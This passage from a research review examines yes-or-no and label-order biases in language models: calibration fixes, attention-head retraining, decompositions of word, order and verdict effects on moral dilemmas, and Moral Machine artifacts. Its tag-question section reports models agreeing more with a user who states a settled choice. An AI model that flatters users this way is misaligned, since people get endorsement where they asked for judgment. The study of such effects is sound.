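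The bias score compares a model's results in two formats, yes-or-no answers and statements. The gap for each format is the model's accuracy on questions where "no" was right minus its accuracy where "yes" was right. The bias score is half the difference between the two gaps. If the gap is 30 points with yes-or-no answers and 10 points with statements, the score is 10 points.

When the model lacked the knowledge, this score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The bias was generally weaker when the model had an answer to draw on, even a wrong one. Song and colleagues describe "no" as a shortcut that models take when they lack the knowledge.

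Models may lean toward "no" in checking tasks partly because most specific claims that someone might propose are false, which often makes "no" a sensible guess. It is less sensible in these tasks because experimenters make half the proposed answers correct. But the same reasoning should affect the choice between two statements just as much, so it doesn't explain why the yes-or-no format makes the lean stronger.

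Offering "Unanswerable" as a third option reduced the lean in most cases. On questions outside GPT-4o's knowledge whose right answer was "yes", 62% of its "no" answers changed to "Unanswerable", compared with 34% of its "yes" answers. But the option also led Qwen-2.5-7B to change 60% of its correct "no" answers to "Unanswerable" on questions within its knowledge. Supplying a relevant passage also reduced the lean. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased it, although reasoning first reduced the number of double "no" answers in OMIT's moral dilemmas, so reasoning is not a dependable remedy.

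### Tag questions and newer models

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) covers much newer models, starting with 45 in July 2026 and reaching 106 by October. Each model answered "Yes" or "No" to questions about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so any preference for one option cancels out. Some prompts added a tag, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?"

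| Question without a tag | "Yes" without a tag | "Yes" with "right?" | "Yes" with "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

A model that chose one name for each decision would answer "yes" half the time when asked of each name, "Is it the better choice?" When the question showed both names, models answered "yes" only 31% of the time, so they often answered "no" for both. When asked "Should I go with Luna?", they often answered "yes" for both names, which is consistent if either name would do. The same models therefore look biased towards "no" or towards "yes" depending on the wording.

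A "no" in this experiment may also mean that the model declined to choose. A human coder read a sample of replies longer than one word and classified 24 of the 47 that opened with "no" as refusals or "it depends" answers. Parikh therefore reports only how often models agree and does not treat "no" as disagreement.

The tag "right?" tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones. Compared with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. In Anthropic's models, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families showed this reversal. The newer models' resistance persisted in 48 of 49 models when the letters A and B replaced the answer words, so it is not a preference for the word "no". Some of the older models' agreement does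 seem to have come from a tendency to say "yes", since the tag's effect on Phi-4 fell from +24 points to +6 with letters.

The difference between older and newer models holds for one wording, but two results count against the broader conclusion that newer models have learned to resist flattery. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. With "Should I go with Luna?", older models also resisted the tag, so release order no longer predicted the effect. Parikh could not separate release date from capability, and so leaves the cause of the generational difference open.

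### Why the studies disagree

Some models appear in several of these studies, and their bias varied from one study to another, which differences between models can't explain. Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards "yes" on Braun's agreement questions and, slightly, in the tests by Hwang and colleagues. In Parikh's study, it answered "yes" 68% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 33% when the question named both options, and 83% to "Should I go with Luna?" GPT-4o barely favoured either answer in the first two studies, but Song and colleagues found that it favoured "no" when it lacked knowledge.

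Difficulty probably explains some of these differences. Models were close to guessing on the mathematics checks, so a bias could easily decide the answer, whereas GPT-5 could settle most grammar questions on their merits. The studies also differ in what they count as unbiased. Bhatt and Ivanova compare "yes" with "no" directly, on questions with balanced answers. Lu and colleagues compare yes-or-no answers with a rating scale, and Braun compares them with a choice between named options. If models are also biased when they use the scale or choose between named options, that bias appears in the result with its sign reversed.

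The method of reading the answer also differs. Bhatt and Ivanova measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" immediately after the question, while Hwang and colleagues let the models reason first. No study has varied all of these features on one set of models, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Attention to the word "no"

Yu and colleagues suggest that attention heads which give more weight to the word "No" than to "Yes" in the prompt push a language model towards answering "No". A model has many attention heads in each of its layers. At each token, a head gives weights to the tokens before it and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. If the prompt includes the instruction "answer Yes or No", a head can therefore give more weight to one of these words than to the other.

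Their negative attention score measures this. Write a(Yes) and a(No) for the weights that a head gives to the two words from a later token. The score adds up the following quantity over all the tokens after the instruction:

(a(Yes) + a(No)) × ln(a(No) / a(Yes))

Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes". Its contribution is 0.40 × ln 3, or 0.44. With weights of 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is the same but the contribution is only 0.004, because most of the head's attention is elsewhere. The contribution is zero if the weights are equal and negative if "Yes" has the larger weight. Adding the contributions of all the heads gives the model's score.

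Across 1,500 questions, this total correlated with a model's confidence in "no", with coefficients from 0.36 to 0.63 in four models. Yu and colleagues also listed the 100 highest-scoring heads separately for general knowledge, mathematics and logic. The lists shared 74% to 80% of their heads, so largely the same heads favour "No" whatever the subject.

To test whether these heads matter, Yu and colleagues retrained them:

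1. They collected questions that the model could answer correctly, and turned each into a check whose right answer was "yes".
2. They kept the checks to which the model wrongly said "no" as training examples.
3. They selected up to 30 high-scoring heads and adjusted the parameters that determine each head's attention weights, one head at a time.
4. They undid any change that raised the score, and stopped once the total fell below the lowest value seen on checks that the model had answered correctly.

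On the questions that require combining several facts, Llama-3-8B's recall rose from 56% to 68% and its accuracy from 72% to 76%, as should happen when a bias is removed. On school mathematics, Mistral-7B's recall rose from 16% to 78%, but its accuracy only rose from 50.1% to 51.2%. The precision figures imply that it accepted about 75% of the wrong answers, up from about 15%. The model still couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its strong bias towards "no" had become a strong bias towards "yes".

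Retraining randomly chosen heads worked less well, which suggests that the selected heads matter. But the answer to every training example was "yes", so some of the increase in "yes" answers may come just from training on that answer. "No" also comes after "Yes" in the instruction, so a head that favoured the later of two words would get the same positive score as one that favoured negation.

### Correcting the probabilities

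Adjusting the model's output takes fewer resources than changing the model. The experimenter estimates how strongly the model favors "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, and subtracts that amount from the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Positive log-odds mean that the model answers "yes".

One way to estimate the lean is to give the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and record its log-odds. Another is to average the log-odds over real questions, half of which have "yes" as the right answer. An unbiased model should average about zero on such a set. In this invented example, the content-free input gives −1.5 and the average over real questions is −0.7:

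| Right answer | Original log-odds | Minus content-free baseline | Minus average over real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Yes | −0.3 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| No | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| No | −1.9 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The original model outputs "no" for three of the four questions and gets three right. The content-free correction overshoots, so the model outputs "yes" three times and still gets three right. Subtracting the average produces two "yes" and two "no" answers, all correct.

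Bhatt and Ivanova's experiments followed the same pattern. A content-free correction overshot in three of their four combinations of question set and prompt. In one of those three, the average bias ended up about as large as before but in the opposite direction. A correction based on the questions themselves removed 91% to 106% of the bias.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, developed the second approach into a general method. RBCorr needs about 100 calibration questions with known answers, and subtracts the average log-probability of each answer option. They compared it with an established content-free method on the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The yes-or-no accuracies were:

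| Question set | Model | Original | Content-free | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic | Post-trained | 78.8% | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | Base | 59.0% | 70.8% | 87.9% |
| Reading comprehension | Post-trained | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things | Base | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Properties of things | Post-trained | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
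| Questions with context | Base | 65.9% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Questions with context | Post-trained | 75.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

The base model gained most on reading comprehension, where it had answered with the same word 91% of the time. Its original score was evidently well below its actual comprehension. The post-trained model had less bias to remove and gained much less.

A correction calibrated on one dataset, model or prompt format rarely works on another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Corrections met this standard in 22% of transfers to another dataset and in 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format. A developer who rewrites the prompt would therefore have to calibrate again.

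These methods also need the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which anyone can read from an open-weight model. Many companies that host models return only the text, or the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Counting repeated answers is a poor substitute, because if all 100 answers are "no", the count doesn't show how close the model was to answering "yes". Retraining attention heads requires more access still, because it changes the model's parameters. For most hosted models this leaves counterbalancing, which needs only the text of the answers.

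## Separating answer word, printed order and verdict in yes-or-no answers

Several biases could lead a model to answer "no" to both a question and its opposite. Huang tried to tell them apart by asking ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the same 20 moral dilemmas in more than 200 formats. Nineteen of the dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues, and Huang adapted the twentieth from the same set. Eight of the models ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million calls.

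### Three reasons for the same "no"

Suppose a question ends with the instruction to answer "yes or no", and the model answers "no". It may favour the word "no", whatever the word means in that question. It may favour the option printed last. Or it may favour rejecting whatever the question proposes, and would then choose "B" just as readily if "B" stood for "no".

A flip pair that swaps "approve" for "oppose" measures only the sum of a model's biases toward an answer word, a printed position and a verdict, because in both versions the answer "no" comes last and rejects what the question proposes. Huang therefore varied the printed order and the answer labels as well as the verb.

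Developers need to know the cause of a bias because each cause has a different remedy. Alternating the printed order cancels an order effect, and neutral labels remove a preference for a particular word. A tendency to reject or to affirm remains after both changes, and cancels out only if the developer also asks the opposite question.

### Estimating the stance from ratings

Huang first measured each model's stance without asking for a yes or a no. The models rated how acceptable an action was and, separately, how acceptable the alternative was. Huang used 24 versions of the question, which combined the two courses of action with two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), both scale directions, and three wordings (whether the action was acceptable, was right, or should happen).

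The stance, θ, is the action's rating minus the alternative's, with both converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the versions. If a model rates the action 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4 out of 10, θ is 0.3. Stance ranges from −1, full support for keeping a moral rule, to +1, full support for breaking it for the greater good.

These ratings were fairly stable. For a given dilemma, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the configuration, while ratings across dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the scale's two units. The ratings are precise enough to rank the dilemmas, but a θ of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from a tie. In a typical configuration, about 90% of the variation came from the format of the question and 10% from repeated calls.

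Stable ratings can still be uninformative. The ratings from Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open-weight model that Huang tested separately, varied by only 0.20 between versions, mainly because the model rated almost everything near the middle of the scale.

The ratings also show why an unusual stance shouldn't count as a bias. Gemini 3 Flash gave the dilemma titled "Rwanda" a θ of +0.99, while the other leading models averaged −0.67. It argued for the same position in its written explanations, and its ratings stayed consistent when the scale was reversed. Huang therefore treats the result as a real moral disagreement.

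### Splitting the shift between word and order

Huang next asked each approve-or-oppose question with the answers printed as "yes or no" and again as "no or yes". Write b₁ for the bias when "yes" comes first and b₂ for the bias when "no" comes first, with negative numbers meaning a lean towards "no". Then:

word part = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

order part = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

The two parts add up to b₁, the bias that an experimenter would find by using only the usual order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, Huang's figures imply the following:

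| Printed order | Bias | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | −0.91 | 95% |
| "no or yes" | −0.48 | 74% |

The average of the two biases gives −0.70 for the word, and half their difference gives −0.21 for the order. Together they make up b₁ = −0.91. Sonnet 4.5 favours the last option, but it answers "no" most of the time even when "no" comes first.

The split is algebra, so it is exact for any two numbers. The evidence for an order effect is the difference between the two biases. The word part still combines a tendency to use or avoid the word "no" with a tendency to reject or accept, because saying "no" and rejecting always go together in a yes-or-no question.

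The next table gives the results for all ten models, each at its lowest reasoning setting except the two Gemini models, which ran only at a high setting. The last column comes from the neutral-label test described below. Some parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Overall bias | Word part | Order part | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
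| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
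| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

Only Claude models had a large overall bias, but one Claude model, Sonnet 5, leaned just slightly towards "yes", so the company alone doesn't predict the bias. The release date doesn't predict it either, since Opus 5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more biased.

Printed order can have a large effect on questions like those that Cheung and colleagues used, which ask about two opposite courses of action instead of approval and opposition. When Huang put pairs of such questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave compatible answers, one "yes" and one "no", to 6% of the pairs when the instruction said "yes or no" and to 67% when it said "no or yes". For Sonnet 4.5, the same change raised the figure only from 6% to 21%, as expected from its larger word part.

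### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

To separate the word from the verdict, Huang told the models to answer with a single letter, such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Half of the questions swapped the meanings of the letters, and half listed the letters in the opposite order. The table shows how three simple habits would play out in the four resulting versions of one question:

| "A" means | Listed first | Always affirms | Always picks "B" | Always picks the last |
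|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | A | B | B |
| Yes | B | A | B | A |
| No | A | B | B | B |
| No | B | B | B | A |

Each habit produces a different pattern of answers. Asking all four versions of the question with "approve" and again with "oppose" gives eight versions, and changing the verb separates the habits from the model's stance. Verdict attachment is the share of answers across all eight versions that affirm, minus the share that reject.

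Luna was close to unbiased by the usual test, with an overall bias of −0.08, or 54% "no" answers. When the answer labels were letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), so it affirmed 71% of the time. A consistent model would affirm half the time, but Luna often affirmed both the "approve" and the "oppose" version of a question. Its verdict attachment was positive in all fifteen combinations of five label sets and three reasoning settings, from +0.16 to +0.42, so the letters "A" and "B" don't explain the tendency to affirm.

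Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse. Its verdict attachment in the letter test was only +0.04, which suggests that its large lean towards "no" came from the word and not from a general tendency to reject. But it chose the letter "B" about 70% of the time, whatever "B" meant, so replacing the words introduced another bias. The letter test also had usable results for only 11 dilemmas in this configuration. With the digits 1 and 2, which covered 18 dilemmas, the verdict attachment was −0.13, so a weak tendency to reject remains possible.

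A wider comparison of thirteen label pairs, ranging from letters and symbols to the words for yes and no in several languages, supports the idea that the answer word matters. The Claude models without reasoning generally favoured the negative label more strongly as the labels became more like "yes" and "no". Their preferences between arbitrary labels were less predictable. Opus 5 leaned towards "B" over "A" by 0.32 but had almost no preference between 1 and 2.

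It is less clear why Luna's verdict attachment doesn't appear in its yes-or-no answers. A pull towards the word "no" may be cancelling a tendency to affirm. If the two simply add, that pull would have to be −0.45 to reduce a verdict attachment of +0.42 to a word part of −0.03. But Luna showed almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02), and it favoured "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). Alternatively, having to translate a verdict into a code may make Luna affirm more often, in which case its yes-or-no answers never contained a hidden tendency to affirm.

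*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, the July 2026 version of the study, reported that verdict attachment was about zero in every leading model it tested. That was a fair summary of those five models, but the revised version changed the conclusion after adding Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5, which all had a verdict attachment above +0.2.

The order effect also depends on the labels. Sonnet 5's order effect was only −0.04 with "yes" and "no", but with letters it favoured the last-listed option by 0.22. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini leaned 23.3 percentage points towards the last option in yes-or-no answers but 15.8 points towards the first when restating its view openly. The ranking of companies' models can change as well. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which shuffled the answer options, GPT chose the second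 of two arms-control options 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%.

### Why the bias disappears on easy questions

The S-shaped curve that Huang uses to explain why bias shrinks under a strong stance has two adjustable quantities:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The model chooses the action with probability p₊ when "yes" favours the action and p₋ when "no" does. Huang calls m susceptibility. It measures how far the format moves the model along the rating scale, and it is negative when the move is towards "no". Huang calls s decisiveness, although a smaller s means a more decisive model. It measures how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes.

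With m = −0.2 and s = 0.3, the equation gives:

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.98 | −0.06 |

The format shifts the model by the same 0.2 in every row. At θ = 0 that turns a tie into a two-to-one preference, while at θ = 0.9 the model chooses the action almost every time either way. Gemini 3 Flash may therefore be more susceptible than its results suggest. Only 3 of its 18 dilemmas were near a tie, so its overall bias of −0.03 is weak evidence of how it would answer harder questions. GPT-5.4 mini's results are better evidence of low susceptibility, because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were near a tie and its word part was still about zero.

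Although s and temperature both control how sharply probabilities change, temperature acts only when the software samples an answer, whereas s describes how the model's stance relates to its probabilities. When Huang checked this on two open-weight models, their sampled answers matched their probabilities at effective temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90, while s was about 0.3 for both. Turning on reasoning roughly halved s.

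If m and s describe the model rather than the particular dilemmas, they should predict its bias on new ones. Huang tested this with Haiku 4.5 on ten further dilemmas, five of them about AI systems in settings such as parole and organ transplants. Huang collected ratings for the new dilemmas, and recorded a prediction before decoding any yes-or-no answers.

| | Average on the original dilemmas | Prediction for the new ones | Result |
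|---|---|---|---|
| Word part | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Order part | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The equation's predictions were close, but so was the assumption that the new dilemmas would have the same averages as the old ones. That assumption was less accurate than the equation on the word part and more accurate on the order part. The equation predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 for the word part and 0.39 for the order part. It explains well why bias shrinks as a stance becomes stronger, but this test gives little reason to trust its forecast for any one question.

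### What more reasoning changed

The next table compares each model's lowest reasoning setting with its highest. It leaves out the Gemini models, which had only one setting, and Sonnet 5, which produced no reasoning on 99% of calls at its higher setting.

| Model | Word part | Order part | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
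| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.23 |

Reasoning reduced the order part in all four Claude models and the word part in all but Sonnet 4.6, where it barely changed. The main analysis left out about a third of Sonnet 4.6's answers at the highest setting because they were in bold with a full stop and the software didn't recognise them. Including them gives a word part of −0.11, still not clearly different from its starting value.

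More reasoning didn't always reduce bias. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 mini's word part rose from almost zero to +0.18 towards "yes", and its verdict attachment rose from +0.22 to +0.32. Both fell again at the high setting. Luna's verdict attachment fell by almost half but remained well above zero.

Even where reasoning lowers the average bias, it may not help on the closest questions. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced m for the word part from −0.42 to −0.17, but s also fell, from 0.38 to 0.14. The equation then predicts that the bias shrinks from −0.41 to −0.15 on a dilemma with θ = 0.4, but goes from −0.50 to −0.54 on an exact tie. Haiku's reasoning seems to have narrowed the range of dilemmas that the format could sway, without reducing the bias on the closest ones. These numbers are approximate, because many of Haiku's answers with reasoning were unanimous, which makes the curve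 hard to fit.

Reasoning also changed the GPT models' stance. Their average θ rose by 0.10 to 0.19 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, towards breaking the rule for the greater good. The Claude models' averages changed by less than 0.04. Turning on reasoning to reduce a format bias may therefore also change a model's moral judgments.

The name of a reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 used a median of 639 and Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. At its low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. A study that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

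### Free-text answers with separate transcription

The remedy Huang tested removes the answer options. Huang gave the models a dilemma and told them to state in their own words the one course of action they would take, without replying yes, no or a letter. Another model then read each reply and classified it as one of the two possible courses of action or neither. Huang used two models as judges, one from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and one GPT model.

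The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice, not which one. To check the judges for their own order or label bias, Huang also swapped the options in their instructions and gave the options neutral labels. Neither change reversed any choice. Huang then read 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with the Opus judge on 88% of them and the GPT judge on 78%. Almost all of these disagreements were also about whether the reply had made a choice.

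About 97.5% of replies committed to a course of action, which counts against the idea that models say "no" to opposite questions because they have no preference. For a typical configuration, the choices in free text had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, so the two methods rank the dilemmas similarly. They may still disagree about the point at which neither course is preferred, because a constant shift towards one course would leave the correlation unchanged.

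Free text removes the printed words, labels and order, so biases towards them can't affect the answer. It can't remove an effect of the story itself, such as which course of action the dilemma mentions first. It also needs at least one extra call per answer, and in this study it did not cover Haiku 4.5, one of the two most biased models. Averaging over several formats may be more practical for a developer whose software needs a yes or no millions of times.

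### How far the results extend

The main comparisons use at most 18 dilemmas, because some models often refused to answer two about a vet. Huang's simulations suggest that the 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 90% of the time on average. The intervals also do not account for the number of comparisons. Of the 276 main estimates, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. Many of the biases must therefore be real, but a small one whose interval barely excludes zero may not be.

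Unusable answers also weaken the figures for Sonnet 4.5. When asked without reasoning whether it opposed an action, it gave a usable yes or no on 98% of questions that had "yes" printed first, but on only 56% of those that had "no" first. Huang calculated its biases from complete sets of versions, which were 43% of the total. The overall lean towards "no" is too large for the unusable answers to explain easily, but the exact division into −0.70 and −0.21 is less certain than it looks.

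The dilemmas are also public, so the models may have been trained on them. That could make the models' answers firmer and hide some bias. This matters less for comparisons between formats, because every version of a question describes the same dilemma.

A more serious objection is that "approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites. A person with mixed feelings might approve of a plan in one respect and oppose it in another, and Luna's tendency to affirm both could reflect something similar. Having no opinion can't explain this tendency, because someone with no opinion would affirm neither.

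Huang tested the objection on three configurations by replacing the whole question, so that the two versions asked about opposite courses of action. Luna's results changed considerably:

| | "Approve" and "oppose" | Opposite courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bias | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Word part | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Order part | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Verdict attachment | +0.42 | +0.13 |

The interval for the new verdict attachment runs from −0.03 to +0.28, so the attachment may be zero. Luna also went from almost no overall bias to a moderate lean towards "no". The table gives some support to the cancellation explanation, because subtracting the verdict attachment from the word part leaves a word pull of −0.42 with the new questions, close to the −0.45 found with "approve" and "oppose". Luna may have had a steady pull towards "no" all along, which became visible once its tendency to affirm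 weakened. Either way, +0.42 describes how Luna answers only one kind of question. The two Claude models in this test kept their lean towards "no", and their word parts grew from −0.40 to −0.58 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.70 to −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5.

A model's bias can also change while its name stays the same. Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 11 groups of questions, about seven weeks apart. One measure of its order effect roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its overall bias stayed at −0.27. The sample is small, but the change is a reason to record when a test took place.

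Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since the ones Huang tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the full design on them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. On its index of acquiescence, the median general-purpose model shifted by 0.21 of a human standard deviation, while some specialised "decision models" shifted by as much as 3.54. The index doesn't separate a pull towards a word from a tendency to affirm. Parikh's tag-question study also includes newer models, but it measures a different quantity. Results varied so much between Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 that figures for earlier models are a poor basis for predicting the biases of later ones.

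## Moral Machine choices that reversed when labels and order changed

Some studies of models' values avoid the words "yes" and "no" by asking the model to choose between two labelled outcomes. The model may still choose an outcome because of its label or position. In experiments about self-driving cars, such a preference could be mistaken for moral values.

The experiments use the Moral Machine task, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can either continue ahead or swerve. Each option kills one group and spares another. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people made 39.61 million of these choices in the original online experiment.

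### How Takemoto measured preferences

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, presented the task as text to four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. In "Case 1" of one scenario, the car continues ahead and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal, sparing a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. In "Case 2", the car swerves into a barrier, killing the passengers and sparing the pedestrians. The model had to choose the better case. GPT-4 received 10,000 scenarios and the other models 50,000 each.

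A program generated the scenarios by varying nine attributes. Six describe the groups: gender, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and whether the characters are people or pets. The other three are whether a group is inside the car, whether the pedestrians are obeying the signal, and whether the car has to swerve.

Takemoto expressed each preference as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the change in the probability that the model spares a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over the other attributes. For gender:

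AMCE = P(spared | women) − P(spared | men)

If a model spares the women in 55% of the scenarios that set women against men and the men in 45%, its average marginal component effect (AMCE) for gender is 0.10. People's AMCE for age was 0.49, so they spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one. The AMCE equals the stance z if each outcome appears equally often under each label and in each position. Otherwise, it also reflects the model's bias toward particular labels or positions.

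GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favoured women more strongly than people do, while Llama 2 mildly favoured men. Takemoto concluded that the models' choices broadly matched people's preferences but tended to be more uncompromising. The models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

When PaLM 2 had to justify sparing the less fit group, it often answered that fewer people would die, although the two groups were the same size. This already suggested that the content of the dilemmas might not explain every choice.

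### Reversing the labels and the content

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the Llama 2 experiment and found almost identical preferences, including the one for sparing men. They then changed the layout. The table calls the two outcomes X and Y, and shows what two simple habits would produce:

| Version | What the model reads | Always picks the first option | Always picks "Case 1" |
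|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Case 1: X, Case 2: Y | X | X |
| Labels reversed | Case 2: X, Case 1: Y | X | Y |
| Content reversed | Case 1: Y, Case 2: X | Y | Y |

One version kept the original order but replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A model that chose based only on the outcomes would make the same choice in all three versions.

In the original version, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. When the labels were reversed, it strongly preferred "Case 1" regardless of the content. When letters replaced the case labels, it almost always either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. This change also reversed nearly all of the nine inferred preferences, even though the scenarios were the same.

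Oh and Demberg, like Takemoto, excluded replies that chose neither option, such as "I cannot choose between the two cases." These made up about 20% of Llama 2's replies in the original version. Oh and Demberg consider such a refusal a good response in principle, but it doesn't affect the AMCE, which is calculated only from replies that chose an option. Both studies left out the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it refused so often.

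### How a label effect can pass for a moral preference

Llama 2 chose "(B)" almost every time, which should have produced AMCEs close to zero, because in a balanced experiment each option spares the men as often as the women. They were far from zero, so Oh and Demberg checked the program that generated the scenarios.

The attributes were distributed unevenly between the two cases. About 8,400 scenarios set men against women, and choosing "Case 1" spared the men in 75% of them. Choosing "Case 1" also spared the larger, older, fitter or higher-status group, and pets rather than people, about 75% of the time. Passengers and pedestrians never switched places.

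Suppose a model ignores gender and simply picks one label 80% of the time. In this invented example, it decides 100 scenarios that set men against women:

| How often "Case 1" spares the men | The model's habit | Men spared | Women spared | Gender AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | Picks "Case 1" 80% of the time | 65 | 35 | −0.30 |
| 75 of 100 | Picks "Case 2" 80% of the time | 35 | 65 | +0.30 |
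| 50 of 100 | Either | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the first row, the model spares the men in 80% of 75 scenarios and 20% of the other 25, for a total of 65 out of 100. It seems to favour men, but when its label preference changes, it seems to favour women.

If a model ignores the content, its false preference for women is (2q − 1)(2r − 1), where q is the share of scenarios in which "Case 1" spares the women and r is the share of answers that pick "Case 1". For Llama 2, q was originally about 0.25 and r about 0.53, which gives −0.03. That might account for a mild preference for men, but picking "Case 1" 53% of the time is too slight a bias to produce a large one. With letters as labels, the model hardly ever picked the first label, so r was near zero and the formula gives about +0.49, a strong preference for women.

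### What survived in balanced scenarios

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each attribute value was equally likely to appear under either label, and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, picked "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time, and most of their AMCEs were close to zero. The exception was a preference for passengers over pedestrians. The two versions chose "Case 1" in only about 1% of the choices between passengers and pedestrians, and they favored the passengers in almost all of those.

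GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed preferences on several attributes, but many of them differed substantially from Takemoto's results. GPT-4 also chose "Case 2" in 59% of scenarios and "Case 1" in 33%. If it had the same bias toward "Case 2" in the original scenarios about gender, the label alone could have added about 14 points to its apparent preference for women. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reports that preference as 0.4, or 40 points, so the label might explain about a third of it.

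Oh and Demberg then put four open-weight models through sixteen formats, which combined the two label sets with eight versions of the prompt. Some versions changed only punctuation or a few words. The middle columns show how often a model's choice differed from its choice in the original format:

| Model | Labels reversed | Content reversed | "(A)" and "(B)" | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
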